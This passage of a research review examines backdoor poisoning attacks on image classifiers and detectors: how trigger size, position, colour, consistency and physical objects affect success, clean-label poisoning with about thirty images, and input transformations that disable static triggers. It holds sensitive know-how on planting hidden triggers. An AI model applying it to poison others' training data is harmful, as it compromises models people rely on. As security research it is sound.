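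The theory does not require a strictly static trigger. The attacker uses one rule for altering images, but the rule may change different pixels in different images. In the main example, the altered images only need to share a consistent change in some feature that is zero in clean images.

### Strength and direction

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker adds exactly the same change to every poisoned input. They count an attack as successful if, as the training data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered data shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean data.

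Theoretical work has found that an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the distribution of the clean data, and the direction and length of the change the trigger makes to an image. The squared length is ka² in the notation above, so it depends on both the trigger's area and its contrast. Longer changes work better because they move the triggered images further from the clean ones. At a given length, the best direction is the one in which clean images vary least.

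The minimum length of the change depends on the data. If clean images follow a bell-shaped distribution that varies in every direction, the squared length must grow with the logarithm of the number of training images. Going from a thousand images to a million would roughly double the squared length. If the images don't vary in some direction, a change of any length in that direction works. Wang, Kundu and colleagues use this to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can succeed.

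Their theory doesn't cover whether the changed pixels should be close together. They compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the standard patch changed the low-variance directions less than a warp, an adaptive overlay or an adaptive patch did. By their theory, the standard patch is a poor choice of direction, but it works very well in practice.

Using a longer change helps only up to a point. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied linear models with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. They kept the test-time trigger fixed, like a sticker of a given size. As they strengthened the trigger in training, the attack success rate rose and then fell. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18 with a 2 by 2 corner patch.

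The linear formula explains both halves of the curve. A very weak training trigger requires large weights, which the penalty discourages, whereas a very strong one needs only small weights, so the model reacts less to the fixed trigger at test time. If training uses brightness a and testing uses a′, the score rises by g × a′/a. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues succeeded with faint glasses in training and opaque ones at test time, once they had enough poisoned images for the model to learn the link.

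In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how far a stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned images. For a linear model, success depends on the poisoning rate times the square of the trigger's strength. They then added a single quadratic unit that lines up with the trigger, as a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features. For this model, success depends on the poisoning rate times the fourth power of the trigger's strength.

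The difference is large at low poisoning rates. With one hundredth as many poisoned images, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while the model with the quadratic unit needs one about 3.2 times as strong. If strength is the length of the change and contrast stays fixed, the patch needs 100 times as many pixels in the linear model and 10 times as many in the quadratic one. In a simulation based on the MNIST digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic unit and 15% without it. This helps explain why small triggers work in real networks, but in both models a larger trigger is still easier to learn, and both assume that the trigger always points in the same direction.

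### Triggers as ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is the same kind of thing as other features in the data, such as cat ears. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on images with that feature improves, on average, when the training set includes one more example of it.

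In one experiment, researchers added a small red square to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned images a model's training data contained, the more strongly the model predicted the target label for other images with the square. Its output on clean images stayed the same.

Khaddaj and colleagues then assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reasoned that a successful backdoor takes the model from failing on triggered images to reliably giving the target label, so the added examples must have a large effect at some point. This argument doesn't require the trigger to be small or compact, or to have identical pixels in every image. They also pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats to plant a backdoor in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Adding a hat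 to other pictures then pushed the model towards answering "cat". Adding a tennis ball had a similar effect without any poisoning, because the original data already linked tennis balls to one class.

### How vision transformers represent triggers

These theories describe simplified learners, so they can't show what a large network does with a trigger. In the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, adding a single direction, the average difference between triggered and clean activity, could set off the backdoor. They also removed that direction from the models' weights to test whether the backdoor depended on it. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the backdoor triggered by a whole-image overlay on CIFAR-100 survived the removal.

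Patches and faint spread-out triggers reached that common form in different ways. A vision transformer collects information from the tiles of an image in a separate summary, which it uses to choose the label. Warps, sample-specific noise and slight reductions in colour depth appeared in this summary at earlier layers than static triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the model can detect these faint changes in each tile separately, whereas a static pattern needs a different detector for each position. This also explains why the static cartoon overlay behaved like the patches, because each tile contains a different part of the cartoon.

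The linear model predicts that varying triggers are harder to represent. The warps in this experiment vary in their exact pixels but leave a similar trace in every tile, and the network also represents them with a single direction. The experiment covers only models that already had a working backdoor, so it does not show which triggers are easier to learn.

### Which traits the theory supports

| Work | Small | Localized | Static |
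|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | Not required, and very small changes can fail | Not addressed | One rule for all images, but pixels may differ |
| Wang, Kundu and colleagues | Larger changes work better | Not addressed | Assumed |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Not required | Not required | A recognizable feature is enough |

Learning theory supports static triggers more strongly than small or localized ones. A fixed pattern is easiest for a linear classifier to learn, although a deep network can also learn a trigger whose pixels vary if they share a consistent feature. The theory explains why a small trigger can be enough, but larger or brighter triggers should be easier to learn. The argument for a compact shape is based on an analogy with how convolutional filters work. Attackers therefore need practical reasons to choose small, compact triggers, such as hiding the trigger, leaving the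 main object visible or making something a person can carry.

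## Controlled experiments on size, position, colour and sameness

Researchers can check the theory's predictions by training many models that differ only in the trigger. Some experiments train a new model for each version of the trigger and test it with the same version, which measures how easily a model learns that trigger. Others train a model on one trigger and test it with an altered copy, which measures how much the trigger can change before the backdoor stops working. Several results that seem to contradict each other come from different types of experiment.

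### Small changes in size

In 2023, Abad and colleagues published a large comparison of patch triggers. They used squares whose width and height were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's, coloured them black, white or a randomly chosen green, and placed them in one of the four corners or in the middle. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, four convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. They left out green for MNIST, whose images are grey, which gave 1,920 combinations, and repeated each one five times to average out random variation.

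A slightly larger square often decided whether the attack worked:

| Network and trigger | Success with a 6% square | Success with an 8% square |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, black, bottom right, 1% poisoned | 40% | over 90% |
| GoogLeNet, black, top right | about 10% | over 80% |
| AlexNet on MNIST, white, bottom left | about 10% | up to 80% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a success rate of about 10% means the trigger has no effect. Widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image width multiplies its area by only 1.8. The standard 3 by 3 patch on CIFAR-10 is 9.4% as wide as the image, wider than any square in this experiment, which may partly explain why it works so reliably in other papers.

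Abad and colleagues concluded that trigger size affects success more than the poisoning rate does. The comparison is fairly even because the square's area and the poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four. Extra poisoned images often helped a lot with small squares but made little difference with large ones. Seddik and Seddik's quadratic model, in which area matters more than the poisoning rate, fits this result better than their linear one.

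Later work also found that attacks succeed more often with larger patches. *BadBone* (2026) attacks networks that users adapt to new tasks by adding learned pixels to the input images. As the patch in the bottom right corner grew from 5 to 30 pixels, the success rate rose to 98%. The backdoor did not cause the whole increase, because a network without one also gave the target label more often as the patch grew, for 13.5% of images with the 5-pixel patch and 17.0% with the 10-pixel patch.

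These results do not support the argument that attackers keep patches small to protect clean accuracy. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in almost every case. The largest drop was about two points, for ResNet-152 on Tiny ImageNet. But they averaged these figures over all three patch sizes, and even the largest square covered only 0.64% of the image, so a much larger patch could still harm clean accuracy.

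They also tested two whole-image attacks, the warped trigger WaNet and the sample-specific trigger SSBA. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the patch reached a success rate of 99%, SSBA at most 90% and WaNet 59%. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. These triggers cover far more of the image than a patch, but they are faint and vary from image to image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

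*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) separates area from contrast more clearly by making triggers partly transparent. Small patches needed an opacity of at least 50% to keep a success rate of 100%, but 10% was enough on CIFAR-10 when the trigger covered the whole image. The linear calculation predicts this trade-off between area and contrast, which also fits the poor results with thin, faint glasses.

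A small trigger is therefore somewhat less reliable. It can still work almost perfectly if it has high contrast and the attacker can poison enough images, but other problems are more likely to make it fail.

### Why no position or colour always wins

The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that squares narrower than 8% worked about equally well in every corner but worse in the middle, where the attack succeeded around 10% of the time for every network except AlexNet. Position hardly mattered for squares 8% wide.

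Tiny ImageNet gave the opposite result. A square in the middle worked, while one in a corner usually had a success rate near 0%. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the main object is often off-centre in Tiny ImageNet pictures. In MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures it is in the middle, so a patch there covers part of the object and has to compete with it. They didn't test this explanation, for example by moving the objects.

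The best colour depended on what the trigger replaced. In the corners of MNIST images, white squares worked but black squares did badly, because those corners are already black and stamping a black square there changes nothing. On CIFAR-10, switching a 4% square from black to white raised GoogLeNet's success rate from about 10% to almost 90% when only 0.5% of the images carried it. On Tiny ImageNet, green did better than black or white, and an 8% green square was the only trigger that had much effect in a corner, with success of up to 40%. Green may have done better because photographs contain many black shadows and white highlights but fewer flat squares of that green.

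Several papers from 2026 found that these choices matter much less. *BadDet+* (2026) replaced a blue square on traffic signs with green, red, yellow and multi-coloured ones, and the attack's success barely changed in two object detectors. The main exception was the multi-coloured square, which made one detector less accurate on clean images. In *BadBone*, an attack aimed at any wrong label raised the error rate by 42.0 percentage points with the patch in the centre and 41.5 with it in the corner. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* tested six positions at each of four sizes, from 15 to 30 pixels wide, and reports that the attack worked with every combination.

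*Follow My Eyes* (2026) reports a similar result for models that predict where a person will look in a picture. It defines success as the percentage by which the trigger reduces the model's performance, so its figures aren't comparable with the others here. With 10% of the data poisoned, success was 57.0% for a smaller patch, 59.1% for a round one, 63.3% for one in the bottom right corner and 64.1% for a yellow one.

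These studies don't necessarily conflict with the 2023 results. Abad and colleagues saw the largest effects of position and colour with triggers that were barely strong enough to work. If a trigger is already large enough, or appears in enough training images, a less suitable colour or corner can still work. Models in the newer comparisons were also trained and tested on the same trigger, so the results show that an attacker can choose almost any position in advance, but not that the trigger can move after training.

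### The effect of frozen networks

Abad and colleagues started with networks that others had trained on ImageNet and froze most of the layers. In three of the four networks, only the last layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, could still change. This is a common way to adapt a network to a new task with little computation, but it makes a backdoor harder to learn.

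A frozen network can only recognize the trigger with filters it learned from ordinary photographs. It can't develop dedicated trigger detectors in its first layer the way the digit models by Gu and colleagues did. This limitation probably affects a small square most, because its signal has to pass through many layers that did not learn to preserve it.

When the researchers froze all of AlexNet except its last layer, the attack's success rate was close to 0%. The backdoor began to work when they retrained all the layers that turn image features into a label, although AlexNet still resisted the attack better than the other networks. They suspected that AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off some signals during training, caused this resistance, but they were unsure. Another possibility is that the other three networks were easier to backdoor because their batch-normalization layers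 could still adapt to the trigger.

Tiny ImageNet required unfreezing even more of AlexNet, and the model's clean accuracy fell from around 46% to 22%. Results from such an inaccurate model are weak evidence of how a trigger would behave in a model people use.

Abad and colleagues concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from unfreezing AlexNet, not from a full comparison. Their size threshold of about 8% therefore applies to mostly frozen networks with at most 2% poisoned data, and isn't a general minimum. Gu and colleagues needed only one bright pixel on MNIST, or 3.6% of the image's width, though they trained every layer and used far more poisoned images.

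### Moving or dimming a static trigger

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of changing a trigger after training. The paper is the longer version of their 2021 paper *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Shifting the square by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

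A quarter of the training images carried the trigger, so a lack of examples can't explain the drop. The order of the training steps probably contributed. Training programs often shift and crop images at random to make a model less sensitive to position. Li and colleagues did this before they stamped the trigger, so the background moved while the square stayed in the same place. If an attacker supplied only the poisoned images, the user's program would shift the trigger along with the rest of the image, and the model might tolerate more movement than in this experiment.

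In another test, they kept the square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which originally had a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Making the pixels darker sharply reduced the attack's success, but making them brighter did not. The trigger can therefore work with pixel values that differ from those used in training, as long as it is strong enough, as expected from the linear model.

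Li and colleagues then used this fragility as a defence. A user who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can still move it by changing the whole image before classification. The user can mirror the image, or shrink it by a few pixels, place it at a random position in the original frame and fill the remaining space with black. For example, shrinking a 32 by 32 image to 28 by 28 and placing it at random makes the trigger slightly smaller and usually moves it.

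| Change to the test image | VGG-19: success | VGG-19: clean accuracy | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% | 100% | 94.1% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 91.0% | 0.8% | 93.6% |
| Shrunk by four pixels and padded | 1.6% | 87.6% | 1.5% | 91.4% |

Shrinking the images by only two pixels left the attack's success rate at 22.7% for VGG-19 and 14.9% for ResNet-34. Mirroring reduces accuracy less than shrinking does, but it fails if the trigger is symmetrical. When Li and colleagues tested a symmetrical trigger, VGG-19 still gave the target label for 95.7% of the mirrored images. Shrinking and padding reduced this to 3.7%.

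Changes that left the trigger in place barely affected the attack's success. Strong random noise cut ResNet-34's clean accuracy to 36.4%, but the patch still succeeded every time. Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left its success at 100%. This is consistent with the test with darker pixels, because a brightness change affects the whole image, so the patch still stands out from its surroundings.

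Large triggers can be fragile too. Li and colleagues tested the same defence against a noise pattern that covered the whole image. Mirroring reduced the attack's success from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, and shrinking reduced it to 12.4% and 6.2%. Since the noise was static but neither small nor localized, this suggests that backdoors are fragile because they use an identical trigger every time.

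### Training on varied triggers

To make the backdoor less dependent on position, Li and colleagues randomly mirrored, shrank and padded the poisoned images before training. For the models they tested against the defences, they treated the clean images the same way, so that the black borders could not become a trigger themselves. The patch then succeeded on 100% of test images with either network, whether or not the images had been mirrored or shrunk by up to four pixels. Success fell sharply again when the images were shrunk by more than in training, so the models had learned to tolerate only a limited range of changes.

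Variation also made the trigger harder to learn when poisoned images were scarce. The attack with the symmetrical trigger poisoned only a quarter of the images in the target class, which is 2.5% of CIFAR-10. With varied training, its success on unaltered test images fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19, which Li and colleagues attributed to the small number of poisoned images. Using the same trigger every time therefore usually requires less poisoned data, but the backdoor then tolerates less change in conditions the attacker may not control.

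The same difference appeared with printed images. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the patch on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The model trained on varied triggers labelled the photographs as deer, the target label, while the model trained on a static trigger labelled them correctly. Pictures unlike those in CIFAR-10 gave the same result. Li and colleagues showed a few examples and gave no success rate. The test was also easier than one with a real object, because the patch and the picture were on the same flat sheet and moved together.

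Salem and colleagues varied the pattern as well as the position. In their simplest attack, they filled a small square with new random pixel values for every image and put it in one of four positions. The success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Clean accuracy matched that of an untampered model on MNIST and CelebA and was less than two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10. Two other versions, which generated the patterns with a neural network, did about as well.

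These results show that a trigger doesn't need the same pixel values every time. The random squares still had a lot in common, including size, grainy texture and roughly the same average brightness. A model could learn those features without memorizing any one pattern, which agrees with the theoretical work by Manoj and Blum.

In another experiment, Salem and colleagues gave every label in the dataset a trigger square in its own part of the image and filled all the squares with the same kind of random pattern. The attack again succeeded about 100% of the time for every label. Only position distinguished one label's trigger from another's, so the models must have learned where the square was, even though they apply the same filters across the whole image.

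The most flexible of the three attacks used a generator that made a different kind of pattern for each label, so labels could share positions. The attack worked with 4, 8 and 16 positions. When the researchers let the square appear anywhere, both attack success and clean accuracy dropped considerably. The theory of shared filters would predict a smaller drop, but this model also had to tell patterns for different labels apart, which is harder than detecting a single pattern.

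The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. On MNIST, 30% of the training data had to carry triggers for a success rate of 100%, or about 10% if the generator had been trained beforehand. The square had to be 5 pixels wide, covering 3.2% of the image, and smaller squares lowered both success and clean accuracy. These figures can't be attributed to variation in the trigger alone, because the attack planted a backdoor for all ten digits at once.

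In return, the varied triggers kept working after image changes that had disabled the static patch. On VGG-19, the random squares had a 93.4% success rate after the test image was mirrored, compared with 1.1% for the static patch that Li and colleagues tested on the same type of network. This may be partly because mirroring can move a square to another of the four positions used in training. Adding a four-pixel border and cropping at random left the success rate at 89.2%. Halving the resolution and enlarging the image again reduced it to 57.4%, but also lowered clean accuracy by more than 15 percentage points.

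### Moved and resized triggers in newer models

The experiments by Li and Salem and their colleagues used small images and convolutional networks that were already several years old. Transformer-based object detectors might handle a moving trigger better, because they can combine information from distant parts of a picture. *DETOUR* tests this with DETR, a detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. The patch was 50 pixels wide on 640-pixel images, or 0.6% of the area, and the attack was meant to make the model label every object as a person.

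The attack succeeded 85.2% of the time when the patch was at its trained position in the top left corner, but only 4.5% of the time on average over a grid of positions across the whole image. Attacks with other goals, such as making objects disappear, depended less on the position of the same patch, but their average success across the image never exceeded 58.3%, even when success at the trained position was 100%.

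The paper also describes a zone around the trained position where the trigger still works. In a version that added the patch to the existing pixels instead of replacing them, success averaged about 83% close to the corner. The shifts in this test were at most about 30 pixels, or 5% of the image width. A shift of two or three pixels on CIFAR-10 is 6% to 9% of the width, so DETR may not tolerate much more movement, relative to image width, than the older networks did.

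Alternating the trigger between two positions during training raised the average success rate across the image from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair. The trigger still rarely worked far from both positions. As with the varied triggers in the earlier studies, the model became more tolerant mainly near its training examples.

Shrinking the trigger at test time hurt the attack more than enlarging it. A patch that replaced the original pixels succeeded 87% of the time at its trained width of 50 pixels, around 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Li and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with brightness. A trigger stronger than the one used in training often still works, but a weaker one usually fails.

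One exception comes from image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. *ConSeg* (2025) reports high attack success even when the trigger was far from its training position, and in some cases success went up. But few test images had a suitable place for the trigger at the larger distances, and only two did at 230 pixels.

The older finding has held up for image classifiers. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of earlier attacks by training models on one trigger and testing them with unseen triggers. Most attacks worked well with the original trigger but much less well with the unseen ones. Its analysis suggests that a changed trigger works if it produces similar activity inside the network, even if its pixels look different. That would explain why a small shift disabled the patch in Li and colleagues' tests but random noise did not.

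### Whether a compact shape helps

Size, position, colour and sameness have all had direct tests, but compactness has not. Abad and colleagues used only solid squares, and Salem and colleagues kept every trigger in one block. The closest comparison is the one by te Lintelo and colleagues between a 12 by 12 corner square and sixteen scattered small ones. Besides V-MoE, they tested three other mixture-of-experts models, each on a different dataset. With 0.05% of the training images poisoned, the results were:

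| Model | Image tiles that specialised parts process | Success with one corner square | Success with sixteen small squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 50% | 1.6% | 84.5% |
| E³ | 30% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| ViMoE | 100% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| pMoE | 25% | 58.5% | 96.6% |

The scattered version did better every time. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, these models either discard the tile with the corner square or split the square between tiles. This is supported by a further test on V-MoE with twice as many poisoned images, where success with the corner square rose from 63.6% to 81.5% when the researchers divided the picture into 16 large tiles instead of 576 small ones. A large corner tile is more likely to include part of an object, so the model is less likely to discard it.

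But the explanation doesn't fit all four models. ViMoE discards no tiles, and the corner square fits inside one of its 14-pixel-wide tiles. Yet the attack with that square mostly failed. E³ discards 70% of its tiles, yet the corner square still worked well. Something else must have helped the scattered squares. To isolate the effect of compactness, researchers would have to rearrange the pixels of a single trigger while keeping their number, colours and general location the same.

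## Trials with real objects and cameras

A real trigger object looks different from one photograph to the next. At twice the distance from the camera, it appears half as wide and covers a quarter as much of the image. A flat sticker turned 60 degrees away from the camera also appears half as wide. Lighting changes the object's brightness and colour, and the camera adds blur, noise and compression.

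Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, argue that a model can memorize a fixed digital patch but has to learn to recognize a real object in conditions that were not in the training pictures. A physical trigger can therefore be compact but not strictly static.

The Post-it note on the stop sign and the glasses on five friends had shown that real objects can set off a backdoor, but not how reliably.

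### Seven objects on ten faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger trial. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs. In the other 2,670, they wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings, or one of two temporary face tattoos.

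The researchers started with three networks that could already recognize faces and retrained the last two layers of each to identify the ten volunteers. In the main test, a quarter of the training photographs (about 143, alongside about 428 clean ones) showed the trigger object and were labeled with the target person's name. They tested the networks on the remaining photographs of the same object. They repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target and averaged the results.

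| Object | Success on VGG16 | Success on ResNet50 | Success on DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

An untampered network would score about 10% here. The paper states that every object except the earrings exceeded 90%, but white tape on DenseNet did not. Small dots worked about as well as a large bandana, so size made little difference here.

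Clean accuracy was less consistent. It stayed at 98% or more with VGG16 for every object except the earrings, but with the other two networks it fell to about 90% for some objects, compared with 99% or 100% for untampered models. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop of that size.

Wenger and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. This is far more than the 0.3% at which digital patches often worked in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments, but Wenger and colleagues' training set was so small that 15% of it is only about 75 photographs. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the data, as Manoj and Blum's theory suggests, the required share could be much lower on a larger dataset.

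Two features of the design probably helped the attack. First, the researchers randomly mirrored, rotated and shifted the training photographs, including those with triggers, so the models learned from triggers in many positions. Second, the same ten people appeared with the object in both the training and the test photographs. Chen and colleagues had made their test harder by keeping the test person's face out of training.

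The attack also worked on images other than faces in a smaller test with nine kinds of household object, such as mugs and backpacks. A yellow smiley sticker triggered the backdoor around 90% of the time once more than 5% of the training images included it.

### Blur, compression and video

To imitate a poor camera, Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added noise to them, but left the training photographs unchanged. The attack's success rate stayed high with the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, even when the model made many more mistakes on photographs without a trigger. With some of the smaller objects, the success rate fell along with the model's accuracy on photographs without a trigger. Larger objects therefore have an advantage with poor cameras that success rates on good photographs don't show.

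The researchers also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting and tested the model on still images from the video. The attack succeeded on 95% of these images, according to the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”*. This tests everyday use better than the main trial does, although it covers only one object.

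### Why the earrings failed

Even when 40% of VGG16's training photographs were poisoned with the earrings, the attack succeeded only 80% of the time, and clean accuracy had fallen to 75%.

Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings failed because they hang beside the face. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model showed that it relied on facial features whether or not the person wore earrings. The earrings' small size can't explain the failure, because the tattoos are about as small and worked well.

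The researchers then edited the earrings into different positions and trained three new models for each position. Success fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. They also compared the sunglasses and the bandana in their usual place with the same objects at the neck:

| Network and object | Success on the face | Success off the face | Clean accuracy, off-face trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
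| VGG16, earrings | 99% | 69% | 91% |
| VGG16, bandana | 98% | 72% | 93% |
| VGG16, sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| ResNet50, earrings | 98% | 58% | 88% |
| ResNet50, bandana | 99% | 88% | 66% |
| ResNet50, sunglasses | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| DenseNet, earrings | 100% | 86% | 63% |
| DenseNet, bandana | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| DenseNet, sunglasses | 95% | 100% | 82% |

With VGG16 and ResNet50, every object was a less effective trigger when it was not on the face. The supplement reports the same conclusion for DenseNet, but with that model the bandana lost only three points and the sunglasses gained five. The clearer effect on DenseNet was a loss of clean accuracy.

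The researchers' explanation is that a model that can't use the trigger links the target label to facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned photographs, and then gives that label to clean faces too. Some of DenseNet's 86% success with earrings may therefore have come from those facial features instead.

Retraining only the last two layers probably made the trigger's position more important. The earlier layers had learned to recognize faces, and they may pass on little information about anything next to the face. A network trained from scratch might learn to use earrings, but Wenger and colleagues did not try this.

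The best position here is in the middle, unlike on CIFAR-10, where Abad and colleagues found that small squares worked worse in the middle of the picture.

### When ordinary accessories set off the backdoor

Everyday accessories such as hats and scarves might set off a backdoor by accident, whereas a white square rarely appears by chance in the corner of a photograph. Wenger and colleagues therefore photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories, including headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks, scarves and jewellery, and counted how often each one triggered a backdoor.

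In the bandana models, more than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among the most frequent triggers. In the sunglasses models, accessories set it off 20% of the time on average. When the researchers tested these models with 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one pair set off the backdoor.

The clean training photographs explain much of this difference. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in theirs, so the training data paired glasses with correct names. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the 26 accessories rose above 50%. Training on correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas similarly made the bandana models more selective, but some accidental activations remained.

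This may also explain why other glasses did not set off the backdoors that Chen and colleagues planted. Their dataset of 1,283 people probably included many who wore glasses.

A practical reason to use an unusual trigger with a fixed appearance is that it is less likely to activate the backdoor by accident. An everyday object draws less attention, but similar objects can set off the backdoor while the owner is still testing the model. According to the supplement, the attacker needs an object common enough to look normal but distinctive enough not to turn up by chance.

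### Attackers with less access

In the main trial, the attacker could poison photographs of everyone the model was trained to recognize. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker by adding 65 public figures whose photographs the attacker could not change. The target was one of these public figures, and a quarter of the volunteers' photographs showed the trigger. With VGG16, the sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. With up to 500 people in the dataset, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

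Photographing people with a real trigger is slow, so the researchers instead trained the models on photographs of clean faces with pictures of the sunglasses or the bandana pasted on. They then tested the models on people wearing the real objects, which triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

### Correct labels and only thirty poisoned pictures

Dao and colleagues found that pasted copies are much less reliable when the attacker can poison only a few images. They first posted their study in 2024 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Their face dataset covered 90 public figures and ten volunteers, who were photographed with seven trigger objects. It had 12,675 clean photographs and 9,790 with a trigger. A second dataset covered 46 kinds of animal and included 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

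In most attacks with physical triggers, the poisoned pictures have labels that a reviewer could easily see are wrong, such as "koala" on a photograph of a cat with a tennis ball. Dao and colleagues studied attacks that leave every label correct. The attacker makes faint changes to some real koala pictures so that training on them affects the model in much the same way as training on mislabelled cats with tennis balls. The poisoned pictures do not have to show a ball. After training, a real ball next to a cat sets off the backdoor.

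Each attack used 26 to 30 poisoned pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set, and aimed to make the model mistake one particular class for another. The table compares mislabelled pictures with a pasted trigger, mislabelled photographs of the real object, and the most effective of three methods that keep the labels correct. Success always means that photographs of the real object fooled the model.

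| Trigger and layers retrained | Pasted copies, wrong labels | Real photographs, wrong labels | Faint changes, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer | 72.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Sunglasses, all layers | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard, last layer | 85.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard, all layers | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball, last layer | 72.6% | 89.9% | 95.1% |
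| Tennis ball, all layers | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone, last layer | 35.0% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Phone, all layers | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Pasted copies did worst in every row, and especially badly when the whole network could change. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding by Wenger and colleagues, who poisoned up to 40% of the data and retrained only the last layers. A model may learn something general from pasted copies if it has enough examples, but with 30 it seems to learn details that the real object doesn't reproduce.

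In these rows, attacks that used real photographs with wrong labels succeeded at least 99% of the time on faces, but between 56% and 90% of the time on cats. This difference would be expected if triggers work better when their position and size are consistent, since sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face and cover about the same share of it, while a tennis ball can be anywhere near a cat and appear at almost any size. But the two tasks also used different networks and datasets, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of consistency alone.

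The figures in the last column may be too high for new photographs, because Dao and colleagues used half of the relevant trigger photographs to compute the faint changes and then included those photographs in the test. The advantage over mislabelled photographs is small in some rows. For the tennis ball with all layers retrained, it is 2.3 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

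The method also depends heavily on knowing what kind of network the victim will use. In a test with the tennis ball and four kinds of network, pictures computed for one kind succeeded on another at most 2.4% of the time. Pictures computed for all four together succeeded 87% to 94% of the time on three of them and 37% of the time on the fourth.

### Everyday objects drawn to fit the scene

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* uses an image-editing model to add an everyday object to each poisoned picture, with a size, position and lighting that suit the scene. This is a middle ground between pasting in a trigger and photographing a real object. The trigger is always the same type of object, but its pixels differ from picture to picture.

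The researchers tested this on pictures of 15 dog breeds and 11 types of food, then took 100 photographs of each real trigger object in a suitable scene. The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Trigger | Edited test pictures, 5% poisoned | Real photographs, 5% poisoned | Real photographs, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower with a dog | 95.7% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness on a dog | 89.7% | 61% | 83% |
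| Nuts with food | 93.9% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry with food | 91.2% | 62% | 83% |

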